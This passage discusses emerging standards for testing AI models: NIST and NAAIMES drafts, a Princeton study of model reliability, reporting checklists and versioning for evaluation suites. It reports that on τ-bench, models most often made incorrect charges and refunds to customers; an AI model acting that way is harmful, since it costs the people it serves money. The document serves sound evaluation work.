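The argument for local test suites is that no common set of questions could cover every product's rules. In a 2021 draft, NIST doubted that anyone could develop a single meaningful measure for all of AI. A standard test can also become a routine. A contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights describes how an organisation can become very good at proving that it completed an assessment without showing that the assessment covered the right risk.

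The main documents published so far standardise how to test, but others must set the requirements. NIST's January 2026 draft on benchmark practice has three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Its practices include tracking results, sharing results for individual cases and qualifying claims. Comments closed on March 31, but the news page of NIST's AI centre still listed no final version in early December.

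The Princeton researchers praised the draft's structure but wanted it to treat reliability as a separate objective. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They recommended running each task several times, varying its wording, and reporting how serious the failures are. They also supported releasing full transcripts. On τ-bench, transcripts showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which could not be seen from the final accuracy scores.

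The NAAIMES guidance, completed in July 2026, is on a similar subject but mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what most checks for verbosity, mishandled conflicting instructions and hallucination measure. Operators can use its advice on graders, settings and records, but it doesn't explain how to write their own tests.

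The closest official guide to writing tests is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). In its four-stage method, an organisation starts with its own objectives, then decides what to measure and how. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Two companies that follow it may therefore end up with entirely different test suites.

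International standards bodies have so far contributed some of the shared vocabulary. The joint vocabulary of two of these bodies, ISO and the IEC, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST has outlined a general framework for AI testing that should fit with current and future ISO/IEC testing standards. The outline is part of a series of "zero drafts", which NIST writes as proposals for standards bodies. Those bodies may still change the text, so an operator can't yet treat it as a settled requirement.

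Bean and colleagues offer a reporting checklist with eight headings, including the definition of the quality being tested, the choice of cases, statistical methods and the analysis of errors. They suggest publishing the answers as an appendix and explaining every item skipped. NAAIMES lists what to keep from each run, including the prompts, the replies, the judge's output, the settings and the exact version of the testing code. An operator could combine the two, using the checklist to explain why the test should be trusted and the records to let someone else repeat it.

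The table divides the support company's suite into parts that it could share with other companies and parts that depend on its product:

| Part of the suite | Could follow a common rule | Has to stay local |
|---|---|---|
| Length | How to count words, labels and list markers | The limit of 60 words and its exceptions |
| Conflicting instructions | Recording which instruction the reply followed and whether it disclosed the conflict | Which instruction should win |
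| Hallucination | Naming the source used for checking and counting abstentions separately | The help pages and the questions |
| Grading | Reporting missed failures and false alarms against people's labels | The labelled replies |
| Results | Reporting the model, provider, settings, number of cases and runs, and margin of error | The failures that block a release |
| Planted faults | Reporting which faults the suite caught and missed | The faults themselves |

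Companies could also share a system for numbering versions. NAAIMES recommends a three-part number, in which the first part changes when the design changes significantly, the second when testers add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. If the support company adds follow-up questions to version 1.2.0, the new version is 1.3.0. Reviewers often change their minds about what counts as a failure while they are grading. When they do, readers can tell from a new version number that they shouldn't compare the old and new pass rates directly.

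With reports in this form, the customer comparing 93% with 97% could see that the companies used different definitions or that one judge missed more failures. To find out which assistant makes up less, the customer would still need to test both under the same conditions. They could write 100 questions about features that both products have or both lack, check each reply against the relevant company's help pages, and use the same reviewers for both.
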